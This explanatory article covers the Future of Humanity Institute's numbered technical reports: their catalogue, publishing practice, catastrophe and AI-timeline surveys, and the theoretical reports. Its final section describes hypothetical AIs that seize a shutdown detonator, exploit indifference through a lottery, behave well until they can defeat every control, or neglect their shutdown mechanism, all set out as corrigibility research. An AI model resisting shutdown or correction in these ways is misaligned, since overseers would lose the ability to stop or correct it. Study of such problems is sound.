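# The Future of Humanity Institute's Numbered Technical Reports

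## What were the FHI technical reports, and why did the institute publish them itself?

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research group at Oxford University that studied the long-term prospects of humanity. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005, with money from the donor James Martin, as a three-year project, but it lasted nineteen years. Its staff came from philosophy, computer science, mathematics and economics. They worked at first mainly on the ethics of human enhancement, and later on global catastrophic risk (the risk of events that seriously damage human well-being across the world), existential risk (the risk that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses most of its potential) and artificial intelligence. The FHI researcher Sandberg (2024) writes in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that the institute grew from three salaried researchers besides its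 director to about 40 staff shortly before the pandemic. From 2020 Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, to which FHI belonged, froze FHI's fundraising and hiring. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024. In its own short history, FHI attributes the closure to "administrative headwinds". Sandberg is harsher about the bureaucracy, though he also admits that FHI put too little effort into university politics. Both accounts come from FHI's side, and the faculty might well give a different one.

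Between 2008 and 2024, FHI issued 26 numbered technical reports. A technical report is a paper that an institute publishes itself, under its own number and without a journal's peer review. FHI numbered its reports by year and order, so #2008-3 is the third report of 2008.

Sandberg and Bostrom's *Machine Intelligence Survey* (2011) has the most complete version of the format. Its cover gives the series name, title, authors and number. Below these are a "Cite as" line, which names the institute as publisher and gives a page range, and a disclaimer that the views are those of the authors and not necessarily FHI's. The citation line was useful because a paper with no journal, volume or issue is otherwise awkward to cite. The disclaimer meant that giving a report a number did not commit FHI to anything it said.

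FHI never settled on one layout. Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008) has a plainer title page, with the file's web address under the citation. Cotton-Barratt and Ord's *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (2015) has its report number in a page header. The cover of Newberry and Ord's *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2021) lists the authors' teams within FHI, credits a European Research Council grant, and misspells Newberry's name in the suggested citation.

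### The catalogue

The table follows the fullest list of the reports, the Future of Humanity Institute's *Archived Papers*, a page on the website that preserves the institute's work. A dash means that neither FHI's publication list nor Sandberg's history gives a journal version.

| Number | Authors | Subject | Journal version |
|---|---|---|---|
| #2008-1 | Sandberg, Bostrom | Poll on the chance of global disasters before 2100 | – |
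| #2008-2 | Tickell and others | Record of a workshop on policy foresight and catastrophe | – |
| #2008-3 | Sandberg, Bostrom | How one might copy a brain into software | – |
| #2010-1 | Armstrong | Making an AI indifferent to chosen events | – |
| #2011-1 | Sandberg, Bostrom | Poll on human-level machine intelligence | – |
| #2012-1 | Sandberg, Armstrong | Surviving indefinitely through backup copies | – |
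| #2012-2 | Armstrong | Choosing when unsure which observer one is | – |
| #2012-3 | Armstrong | Game theory of agents who can each act alone | – |
| #2013-1 | Armstrong, Bostrom, Shulman | Safety in a race to build AI | *AI & Society*, 2016 |
| #2015-1 | Cotton-Barratt, Ord | Definitions of existential risk and hope | – |
| #2015-2 | Cotton-Barratt | Which risks to work on, and when | – |
| #2015-3 | Drexler | Safe access to superintelligent problem-solving | – |
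| #2015-4 | Snyder-Beattie and others | Insurers' shared reliance on models | – |
| #2016-1 | Bostrom | Openness in AI development | *Global Policy*, 2017 |
| #2017-1 | Armstrong | A decision theory for agents unsure which observer they are | Unconfirmed |
| #2018-1 | Sandberg | Settling the universe fast | – |
| #2018-2 | Evans and six others | Predicting considered human judgments by machine learning | – |
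| #2019-1 | Drexler | General intelligence as a set of AI services | – |
| #2020-1 | Nelson, Lewis | A UK institute for biological security | – |
| #2021-1 | Ord | UK government risk management | – |
| #2021-2 | Newberry, Ord | Deciding under moral uncertainty | – |
| #2021-3 | Drexler | Language for intelligent machines | – |
| #2022-1 | Karger, Atanasov, Tetlock | Better forecasts of existential risk | – |
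| #2022-2 | Sandberg, Jedlovszky | Defining happiness | – |
| #2022-3 | Sandberg, Jedlovszky | Happiness and Industry 4.0 | – |
| #2024-1 | Sandberg | History of FHI | – |

Eric Drexler's #2019-1 is the eighteenth report in the series, and eight more follow it. People often remember the series as ending in 2019 because Drexler's is the best known of the later reports. There are no reports numbered for 2009, 2014 or 2023.

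Sandberg is on eight reports, Stuart Armstrong on six, Bostrom on five, and Drexler and Toby Ord on three each. At least one of Sandberg, Armstrong and Bostrom is a named author of eight of the first nine reports, which FHI published from 2008 to 2013. This is roughly what one would expect from an institute with a handful of salaried researchers. More surprisingly, the number of reports did not grow with the institute. FHI published nine more from 2015 to 2019, by which time it had around ten times the staff.

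A second official FHI list, on a page at Oxford University's web address, has 20 technical reports, 19 of which are also on the archive list. It lacks seven reports that the archive list includes: #2012-3, #2013-1, #2018-2, #2021-3, #2022-2, #2022-3 and #2024-1. Sandberg writes that FHI lost the ability to update its website in 2022, which explains the absence of #2024-1 and may explain that of the two happiness reports. The other four are older. FHI's general publication list includes them without report numbers, which may be why the compiler of the Oxford list missed them.

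The extra entry on the Oxford list is "Working Paper #2014-1", Sandberg's simulation of when brain emulation might arrive. The archive list includes it too, but among FHI's unnumbered papers. The Oxford list also gives #2008-2 and #2015-4 without numbers, credits them to other Oxford bodies, and labels #2021-1 an "Extreme Risks Working Paper". Only 16 of its 20 entries are numbered technical reports. The archive list is later and fuller, so it is the better guide, but the count of 26 depends partly on how someone classified the papers.

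The numbers also didn't indicate which FHI reports were most important. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), which came out of an FHI workshop and which Sandberg calls influential, has no number, and neither does Jeffrey Ding's 2018 report on China's AI capabilities. The archive page has another 13 unnumbered papers, some of which had also appeared in books or government publications.

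### What the less familiar reports cover

Several of the reports are about how to set priorities or make decisions. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) argues that, other things being equal, people who want to reduce existential risk should work early and favour risks that might arrive early. His reasons are that nobody knows when each risk will come, that extra work brings diminishing returns, and that more people will probably be working on these risks later. His announcement, *Report—Allocating risk mitigation across time*, describes the paper as part of the Global Priorities Project, a joint venture of FHI and the Centre for Effective Altruism.

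Newberry and Ord ask what to do when one is unsure which moral theory is true. They imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to one's credence in it, and they recommend doing what the parliament would choose. They prefer proportional chances voting, under which an option with 30% of the votes has a 30% chance of winning. They also show that existing approaches to moral uncertainty correspond to parliaments with other rules and procedures.

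#2015-4 has an unusual origin. The reinsurance company Amlin brought FHI a worry about its own industry: if insurers all rely on the same few imperfect models of catastrophe, could an error in those models hit everyone at once, as in the financial crisis of 2007–8? The collaboration led in 2015 to a scoring system for this kind of systemic risk. Sandberg thinks it was the first industry collaboration in the history of Oxford's philosophy department. He also says that it was not a natural fit for FHI, which later handed the research on to others.

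Bostrom's report #2016-1 is about openness in AI research. Sharing results and technology might reduce disparities and let more people contribute, or it might spread dangerous capabilities. In #2018-2, Owain Evans and colleagues try to use machine learning to predict the judgments people reach by deliberation.

Some of the later reports are proposals to the British government. In #2020-1, Cassidy Nelson and Gregory Lewis call for a national institute for biological security, and in #2021-1, Ord proposes a "three lines of defence" approach to the country's risk management. The two 2022 reports by Sandberg and K. Jedlovszky are about happiness, one on how to define it and the other on its relation to "Industry 4.0", a common name for the digital automation of manufacturing.

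*Space races* (Sandberg, 2018) works out limits on how fast a technologically mature civilisation could settle the universe, given the energy and matter that near-light-speed probes need and the danger of hitting interstellar dust. If two groups of the same species race each other and each knows what resources the other has, the group with more resources shuts the other out completely. A group also does better if it first expands slowly nearby to gather resources for a fast expansion later.

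The last number, #2024-1, is Sandberg's history of FHI. He calls it an epitaph and warns that it is neither unbiased nor complete.

### Why not journals?

The Future of Humanity Institute says on its archive page that some papers were too brief, too technical or too far from mainstream interest to warrant publication in a journal. This is believable for much of the table. The 2008 poll on global catastrophic risks, for example, is five pages long.

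But this explanation does not fit every report. *Whole Brain Emulation* runs to 130 pages, so if length kept it out of the journals, it was too long rather than too short. The proposals of 2020 and 2021 are about national policy, a conventional subject, and were intended for officials. A strange subject did not rule out journal publication either. In 2013 *Acta Astronautica* printed a paper by Armstrong and Sandberg on how intelligent life might spread between galaxies, which is at least as far from the mainstream as *Space races*. The archive page describes the series in retrospect, so it should be read as a fair summary of the typical report, which may not have been a rule that anyone applied at the time.

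Sandberg gives some background in his history, although he never discusses the series itself. Money was short in the early years, and staff "felt strongly constrained to produce papers that were academically legible". They sometimes took on less relevant topics to pay the bills and fit in with the academic world. From November 2005 to July 2007, before the first numbered report, FHI produced 40 journal papers, 43 articles and book chapters, and 5 books. So a lack of access to journals was not why FHI started publishing its own reports. More likely, FHI built its standing through journal papers and used the reports for work that would have added little to it, such as a conference poll, a workshop record or a short proof.

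Another reason was that FHI cared less than most academic groups about the usual academic rewards. In its first progress report, in April 2006, Bostrom wrote that the institute pursued an "opportunistic research agenda", choosing questions that could be analysed and where new insights would most help humanity to navigate its future. Sandberg concedes that this "did not optimize for standard academic reward". The institute wanted to reach whoever could use the work, whether policymakers, entrepreneurs or researchers in other fields, and a free file on a website could do that without a year of refereeing. In his advice to anyone who wants to start another FHI, Sandberg lists "the normal academic game", credentials and mainstream acceptance among the things the institute played down.

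These two explanations are in tension. The pressure to be academically legible was probably not the main thing holding the reports back, because the series did not grow much when that pressure eased. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that became FHI's largest funder, gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, and Sandberg writes that this left the institute free to follow its own priorities. Yet the series continued at one or two reports in most years, while the extra researchers published their work in journals, conference papers and unnumbered reports. The series seems to have remained a convenient place for papers with no obvious home, as it was at the start.

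### Was it a preprint series?

Only two of the 26 reports were preprints, meaning versions of papers made public before a journal published them. *Racing to the precipice*, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman, came out as #2013-1 and appeared in *AI & Society* three years later, in 2016. Bostrom's #2016-1 appeared in *Global Policy* a year after the report.

The Future of Humanity Institute lists Armstrong's #2017-1 twice among its publications, once as the 2017 report and once as a 2013 article in the *Journal of Philosophy*. It would be odd for the institute to issue a paper as a new report four years after a leading journal had printed it, and Sandberg mentions no such article in his history. The 2013 entry may record a submission or a plan, but it suggests that a version of the paper was circulating well before the institute numbered it.

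The rest look like final versions. In 2024 Sandberg still cited seven of them only as FHI reports, including the 2011 survey and both long reports, #2008-3 and #2019-1. Ord still lists the paper on the moral parliament as Technical Report #2021-2 on his website. In at least one case, the authors chose the series before they had anything to publish. Sandberg and Bostrom told participants in their January 2011 questionnaire that the results would appear as a technical report on FHI's website.

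FHI's researchers also often posted preprints on the public server arXiv. In 2018 Sandberg used arXiv for a paper with Drexler and Ord on the apparent absence of aliens, but released *Space races* as a numbered FHI report. The reports are therefore better described as a house series than as a preprint outlet.

Oxford's online repository gives the review status of *Global catastrophic risks survey* (2008), *Whole brain emulation* (2008), *Existential risk and existential hope*, *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (2017) and *Reframing superintelligence* as "Reviewed (other)", but none of the records names a reviewer or describes a process. The same status is given to the survey, a five-page summary of an informal poll, and to *Reframing superintelligence*, Drexler's book-length #2019-1. At least four of the five records date from 7 and 8 March 2024, less than six weeks before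 FHI closed, so someone entered the status of the 2008 reports about sixteen years after they came out. Colleagues may well have read and criticised drafts, but the entry is poor evidence of anything like a journal's refereeing. The record for *The parliamentary approach to moral uncertainty* (2021), which dates from April 2023, calls it a "working paper" and gives no review status.

That burst of deposits was also useful because a self-published report can vanish with its publisher's website. The address printed on the cover of *Whole Brain Emulation* pointed to FHI's site, but Sandberg's history links to the repository's copy. For the 2011 survey, he has to use a snapshot in the Internet Archive. All 26 reports are now on the archive site, and some files, such as Armstrong's *Utility indifference* (2010), are also still at Oxford's web address. The repository has records for at least seven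 of the 26 and is probably the safest of the three. The university's Bodleian Libraries run it, and CoreTrustSeal, which certifies data repositories, has certified it until February 2029.

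## What did the surveys of 2008 and 2011 find, and how do their answers look now?

The first report in the series, *Global catastrophic risks survey*, gives the median answers to an informal questionnaire from FHI's conference on global catastrophic risks, held in Oxford from 17 to 20 July 2008. The questionnaire asked participants for their best guess at the chance of various disasters before 2100.

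| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotech weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Biggest nanotech accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
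| All nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
| Any cause | – | – | 19% |

The AI row is unusual because the median is the same for a billion deaths as for extinction. For nuclear war, the median falls from 10% to 1%, and for a natural pandemic it falls from 5% to 0.05%. The typical respondent seems to have thought that a superintelligent AI that killed a billion people would go on to kill everyone.

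The top row has probably dated most. Molecular nanotechnology is hypothetical machinery that builds things atom by atom, and in 2008 respondents rated weapons based on it as likely as AI to cause extinction, ahead of every other risk listed. Climate change wasn't on the list, although some respondents wrote it in. Among the smaller disasters, the median respondent gave a natural pandemic a 60% chance. Covid-19 has killed several million people, so if the virus had a natural origin, that pandemic came within twelve years.

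The eight extinction medians add up to 5 + 5 + 4 + 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.05 + 0.03 = 17.58%, slightly less than the 19% for extinction from any cause. The remaining 1.4 points could cover risks that were not on the list, such as asteroids or physics experiments, but the match is partly luck because the listed risks overlap. The 1% for nuclear wars should already be included in the 4% for all wars, and people could fight a war with nanotech weapons or engineered diseases.

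The median estimates for individual risks don't have to add up to the median estimate for total risk. Suppose three people each see only one danger, a different one in each case, and give it a 9% chance. Two of the three answers for each danger are zero, so all three medians are zero. But each person puts the total risk at 9%, so the median total is 9%.

The survey has worse problems than the arithmetic. The text doesn't give the number of respondents. Sandberg and Bostrom left out blank answers, although they admit that some blanks might have meant "zero", and leaving those out would raise the medians. The respondents were also self-selected, and people who attend a conference on global catastrophe probably worry about it more than most. Sandberg and Bostrom tell readers to treat the results with caution.

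On the day after the conference, FHI and Oxford's Policy Foresight Programme held a workshop for academics and policymakers. The workshop report, Tickell (2008), *Record of the Workshop on Policy Foresight and Global Catastrophic Risks*, recommends that the British government fund more research on the most severe catastrophes that could happen in 10 to 50 years, and do more to stop the spread of highly enriched uranium. It also recommends better forecasting methods, including prediction markets and the Delphi method, in which experts revise their estimates after seeing those of others.

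### The 2011 poll on machine intelligence

FHI polled attendees at another of its conferences on 16 January 2011, this time about AI. Sandberg and Bostrom collected 35 forms, a response rate of about 41%. They defined human-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as a machine that can substitute for humans in virtually all cognitive tasks, including those that need scientific creativity, common sense or social skills. They asked respondents for the years by which HLMI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being developed, assuming that no global catastrophe halted progress.

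The median years were 2028, 2050 and 2150. For the 50% chance, the middle half of the answers ran from 2040 to 2080, and the full range was 2030 to 3050. Two respondents thought HLMI impossible, and three put its eventual probability between 50% and 90%. The published dates are for "the remaining responses", so they seem to leave out at least some of the doubters, which would make the medians a little too early.

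Respondents thought industry, academia and the military were the most likely to build HLMI first, with no statistically significant difference between the three, and rated small groups and open-source projects less likely. They were fairly evenly divided on whether the first HLMI would copy the brain closely (8 of 32 answers), take substantial inspiration from it (12) or be completely artificial (12).

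When respondents spread their probability over five possible outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, they put most weight on the two ends. Sandberg and Bostrom found that many individuals gave strong weight to both extremes, so the pattern did not come only from a split between optimists and pessimists at the conference.

The median respondent gave IBM's computer Watson a 64.5% chance of beating two champions of the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in a match that took place within weeks. Philosophers were the most sceptical, with a median of 50%, though the differences between fields were not significant. Watson won, as the median respondent had thought likely, but one event is not enough to judge the group's calibration.

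The survey report describes an informal poll of a self-selected group, and warns of its small size, its simple design and the presence of visiting groups whose members probably shared views. It concludes that the poll has "limited reliability and validity". In his blog post *When will we get our robot overlords?* (2011), Sandberg says the results fit earlier surveys, and suggests that respondents to such surveys tend to share a mental model. If so, agreement between the surveys is weaker evidence than it looks.

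A 2006 poll of a different group supports his suspicion. At a conference for the fiftieth anniversary of AI research, 123 people voted on when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. 41% chose "more than 50 years" and another 41% chose "never".

### How the dates compare with later surveys

The 2006 votes appear in Müller and Bostrom (2016), *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, FHI's larger successor to the 2011 poll. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom sent a questionnaire to 549 people in four groups: participants in a conference on the philosophy of AI, participants in two conferences on general AI, members of a Greek AI association, and the 100 most-cited authors in the field. Of these, 170 people replied. The median years were 2022 for a 10% chance, 2040 for 50% and 2075 for 90%.

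These dates are earlier than those of 2011, but they are for a less demanding milestone. HLMI now stood for "high-level machine intelligence", which only had to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The median date for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2040 among those who attended the general AI conferences and 2050 among the most-cited authors. On average, the first group put the chance that HLMI's long-run impact would be an existential catastrophe at 24%, and the second group put it at 8%.

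The largest surveys are by Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts and her collaborators. Their *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025) reports answers from 2,778 researchers surveyed in autumn 2023 and compares them with smaller surveys from 2016 and 2022. Its HLMI is harder to reach, because unaided machines must do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

| Survey | What the machines must do | Year for a 50% chance |
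|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011 | Substitute for humans in virtually all cognitive tasks | 2050 |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Do most professions as well as a typical human | 2040 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | Do every task better and more cheaply | 2061 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2022 | The same | 2060 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | The same | 2047 |

The forecasts have moved both later and earlier. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, a 2019 survey, people who had already answered in 2016 moved their combined date later, from 2062 to 2076. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when ChatGPT came out, the date moved thirteen years earlier.

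In 2023, Grace and colleagues got very different forecasts depending on how they worded the question. They gave half their respondents fixed probabilities and asked for years, and gave the other half fixed years and asked for probabilities. The first group put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, and the second put it 34 years away. The 2011 questionnaire used fixed probabilities, so the fairest comparison is with the first group, whose date was about 2040. That is about ten years sooner than FHI's conference-goers had expected, even though the 2023 definition of HLMI was stricter. Grace and colleagues also asked when machines could take over every occupation, which sounds like nearly the same event, and the answer was 2116.

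The newest survey here that gives a comparable date for HLMI is AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025), which ran from November 2024 to January 2025 and had 421 respondents. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* deliberately oversimplifies them as junior AI professionals who expect HLMI by 2040 and fear what it might bring. These respondents were also self-selected, but their median forecasts for 2025 were mostly accurate on tests of AI research skills.

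The Forecasting Research Institute has also run a standing panel of experts since June 2025. Its *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports that, as of November 2025, the average expert expected 23% of the panel to say in 2030 that a "rapid" scenario best matched the state of AI. This is a forecast of the panel's opinion, and the institute reworded its report after critics objected that it had presented the figure as the probability of the scenario itself.

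The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that a quarter of the panel's experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous questions in mathematics, by 2040, while another quarter gave only 30%. AI solved one in September 2026. Recent experts have therefore predicted at least one major milestone too late, and 2050 now looks more likely to be too late than too early.

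### Which of the 2011 milestones have been reached?

Sandberg and Bostrom also asked respondents to name a milestone after which they would expect HLMI within five years. Each answer below is one person's guess, but the answers are more informative than the dates because they can be checked now.

One respondent said that AI mathematicians as good as the best humans would be enough. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) reports that on 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. In November, *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) listed three more results. Mathematicians with heavy AI assistance proved that two sets of fluid equations can break down in finite time without any outside force. One of them, Levent Alpöge, also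 used an internal AI model to generate a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a central conjecture in number theory. All three proofs have versions in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

AI has therefore reached the milestone for proving theorems, but it is less clear that it explains its proofs as well as the best mathematicians do. Tao writes that the Navier–Stokes paper still needs work to become a professionally written proof, and the Riemann proof exists only as an enormous body of Lean code.

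**Computer scientists that find useful new algorithms.** Another respondent listed "artificial computer scientists developing novel algorithms of high utility", the full emulation of a dog, and well-validated measures of intelligence, but did not make clear whether one of these would be enough. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) describes a new algorithm for minimum spanning trees, the cheapest sets of links that connect every point in a network. Its running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network, and it makes no random choices. Researchers had looked for such an algorithm for decades. The three human authors write that an AI model generated the main ideas and that they verified and simplified them.

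The algorithm is certainly novel, but its practical utility is more doubtful, because the best earlier method was already extremely close to this speed and a method that uses random choices had reached it. The milestone has been reached if "utility" includes value to science, but this example doesn't settle whether it has been reached if "utility" means savings for users.

The best direct evidence suggests that AI has not reached the milestone of **a human-level AI researcher**. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave models tasks from its own work and graded them by the standards it applies to its staff. In October 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the two leading models scored 65% on average. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of the six models tested, which included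 newer ones, met the employee standard. Epoch's tasks include graphic design as well as planning research, so they are only a rough stand-in for the work of an AI researcher. But a system that fails at them cannot yet substitute for humans in virtually all cognitive tasks.

The five-year forecasts have not yet expired. If the first two milestones were reached in autumn 2026, those respondents would expect HLMI by autumn 2031. The five-year period for the third milestone has not started.

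The list also shows that people pictured AI progress differently in 2011. Ten of the 24 answers mention animal-level intelligence or brain emulation, and the animals named include mice, rats, dogs, monkeys and apes. Respondents seem to have expected AI to match simpler animals before it approached human ability, but AI systems went on to prove research-level theorems without anyone first emulating a mouse brain.

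### Better ways to ask about extinction

Predicted dates for HLMI can eventually be checked, but estimates of extinction risk are harder to check. If humanity survives to 2100, that won't show whether the risk was 1% or 19%, and if it doesn't, nobody will be left to check the estimates. FHI returned to this problem in #2022-1, fourteen years after its first poll. The economist Ezra Karger, the forecasting researcher Pavel Atanasov and the psychologist Philip Tetlock, all from outside the institute, wrote the report. Tetlock is known for his work on "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments.

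Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, start from the fact that ordinary tournaments reward people for predictions that can soon be checked. Their main addition is Reciprocal Scoring, in which the organisers randomly divide highly accurate forecasters into separate teams and ask each team to predict the other's median forecast. The organisers can then score each team within days, even on a question about 2100.

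The method depends on what each team expects of the other. If the other team is trying to find the truth, and the teams cannot communicate or guess each other's habits, a team's best prediction of the other's answer is its own best estimate of the truth. But if everyone expects a lazy guess at a round number, giving that number also wins. The organisers therefore have to prevent collusion and low-effort guessing. Even then, as Karger and colleagues acknowledge, two teams may agree because they made the same mistake.

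They would use the method for more than probabilities. Teams would also look for early events that would tell forecasters most about a later disaster. For an event A and a disaster X, Karger and colleagues define the Evidence Ratio as

|mean P(X given A) − mean P(X given not-A)| ÷ (ε + average standard deviation within the two sets of forecasts),

where ε is a term added to the denominator. The ratio is high when forecasters would change their minds a lot after learning whether A happened, and would largely agree with one another about the new figure. Suppose that they put X at 20% on average if A happens and 5% if it doesn't, with a standard deviation of 5 points in each case. Ignoring ε, the ratio is 3. For an irrelevant event, such as a baseball team winning the World Series, it should be close to zero.

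The report also deals with very small probabilities, which matter for extinction. The Brier score, a common measure of error, hardly distinguishes between them. If an event happens, someone who gave it 1% gets a Brier score of 1.96 and someone who gave it 0.1% gets 1.996, on a scale where 2 is worst. Karger and colleagues prefer a logarithmic score, under which these forecasters would get −4.6 and −6.9, and anyone who had called the event impossible would get minus infinity. They also want to train forecasters to avoid giving a whole set of outcomes a lower probability than its parts. We can't tell from the 2008 medians whether any respondent made that mistake.

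Karger and colleagues are much less convincing about how much all this would help. Their illustrative calculation multiplies several assumed improvements and concludes that policymakers could cut a 10% extinction risk to 5.7%, compared with 8% under ordinary expert advice. They admit that the effect sizes are guesswork.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Karger and Tetlock soon put some of these ideas into practice. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants, roughly half superforecasters and half experts, answered short-, medium- and long-run questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats. Hadshar, who wrote about the results with the institute, describes a four-stage process of forecasting and deliberation. The organisers rewarded good arguments as well as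 accuracy, to find out whether people who disagreed could persuade each other.

In the full results, which the institute published in 2023, the median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1%, and the median expert at 6%. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's forecasts.

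The 2008 respondents' estimate of 5% for AI is close to the AI experts' figure, but their 19% for all causes is about three times the experts' total and nineteen times the superforecasters'. Part of the gap may come from the risks that worried people in 2008, since the two nanotechnology items alone add 5.5 percentage points to the sum of the medians.

Another part may come from asking for percentages. A forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), describes an experiment that the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2023. The median answer for the chance of extinction by 2100 was 5% when the question asked for a percentage. It was about 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower, when the question asked for a "1 in X" chance and gave examples of other unlikely events for comparison. Neither figure is obviously the respondents'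 real opinion. This effect is a serious problem for quick polls like the 2008 survey, and a reason to treat that survey's 5% for AI more as a sign of concern than as a measurement.

By mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could check 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Its paper *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows that superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Across this and three other AI tests, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for experts.

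The evidence does not show that the experts are also more likely to be right about extinction. Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, partly because both were too optimistic about climate technology. The participants who forecast best in the short run did not hold noticeably different views on long-term risk. Individual forecasters even failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend.

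The next large set of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and experts 9%.

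## What did the short theoretical reports show?

Besides its surveys, FHI published seven short theoretical reports between 2010 and 2017. The three that need the most explanation are about making an AI indifferent to a chosen event, surviving forever through backup copies, and racing to build AI.

### Making an AI indifferent to an event

Armstrong begins *Utility indifference* (#2010-1) with a guard who is ready to blow up an AI at the first sign that it is turning against people. This is a weak precaution, because a capable AI would first take control of the explosives, the detonator or the guard. Armstrong proposes changing the AI's goals so that it doesn't care whether the explosives go off. It might still turn against people, but it would have no reason to take control of the detonator first.

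He assumes that the AI has a utility function u, which gives each possible outcome a number, and that programmers can edit this function even if they can't foresee what it will lead to. Let X be a chance event, such as a quantum measurement that sets off the explosives. Take all the possible worlds with the same history up to X. Call the worlds where X happens E1 and the worlds where it doesn't E0. U(E1) and U(E0) are the average utilities of these two sets, weighted by probability. Armstrong's new function v is the same as u except in worlds where X happens, where

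v = u − U(E1) + U(E0).

Suppose U(E0) is 10 and U(E1) is 2. Every world in E1 then gains 8, which raises the average there to 10. If p is the probability of X, the AI's expected utility before this change was 2p + 10(1 − p), so it had a reason to keep p low. After the change it is 10p + 10(1 − p), which is 10 for any p.

In the guard example, the detonator almost always works. The AI values being blown up exactly as much as the rare case in which the detonator fails, so it acts as if the detonator will fail, although it has no false beliefs about the detonator. Armstrong prefers a quantum measurement for X because its probability stays fixed. If the AI could work out beforehand that X was certain, U(E0) would be an average over impossible worlds, and the calculation would divide zero by zero.

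The best-known kind of objection to this scheme involves a lottery. In the discussion of *AI indifference through utility manipulation*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, a commenter imagined a ticket with a 99% chance of losing, worth −1, and a 1% chance of winning, worth 99. On average the ticket is worth nothing. But suppose an AI that is indifferent to its own death buys one and arranges to die if it loses. It survives only if it wins, so survival is worth 99. If indifference makes death worth the same, the plan is worth 99 and the AI should go ahead.

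Armstrong replied that the correction only compares worlds with the same history up to X. By the time the detonator goes off, the AI has already lost the lottery, and it has also lost in the worlds where the detonator fails. Dying with a losing ticket is therefore worth −1, the same as surviving with one. The commenter conceded the point.

Another example from the discussion shows why the histories have to match. An AI values survival at 2. It values its own destruction at 2 if it has a backup and at 0 if it doesn't, and the two cases are equally likely. If someone averages the two cases, destruction is worth 1, so the correction adds 1 to the value of destruction in both. If the AI then learns that it has no backup, it values destruction at 1 and survival at 2, so it is no longer indifferent. Armstrong proves that a rough correction like this is a safe start, as long as the AI refines it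 when it can tell the histories apart.

A more serious objection was that an AI that ignored the explosives would still take account of every other way of stopping it, so it might behave well until it could defeat them all. Armstrong accepted that the explosives weren't an ideal example. He suggested using indifference for an AI that only answers questions. Its answers would pass through a quantum process with a tiny chance of erasing them, and the AI could then be made indifferent to the consequences of anyone reading them.

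The report ends with doubts about AIs that rewrite themselves. Armstrong expects such an AI to keep the correction unless it has a special reason to drop it, such as a threat against AIs that have it. But he admits this isn't guaranteed. The AI could also keep the correction and undermine its purpose, for instance by placing a higher value on defecting in worlds where X never comes up.

A referee would probably have caught some errors in the algebra. Armstrong twice writes p − 1 where he needs 1 − p, which would make a probability negative, and one proof has a fraction upside down. That fraction appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels out, and the errors don't affect the results.

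### From indifference to corrigibility

Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, adapted the 2010 idea for agents whose utility functions change. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, then tested a variant of it. They call an AI corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it or shut it down. Armstrong was one of the four authors, and the other three worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

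One paper describes an agent with one utility function for normal work and another for after someone presses a shutdown button. A correction term makes the two cases equally valuable in expectation. The paper proves that this agent shuts down when someone presses the button, but it also identifies two serious problems.

The first weakness is that the agent won't make even the smallest sacrifice to keep its shutdown behaviour intact. If it writes software to control heavy machinery, it won't make any extra effort to ensure that the machines stop when someone presses the button. Armstrong's 2010 version has a similar weakness, since v gives the agent no reason to prepare for X.

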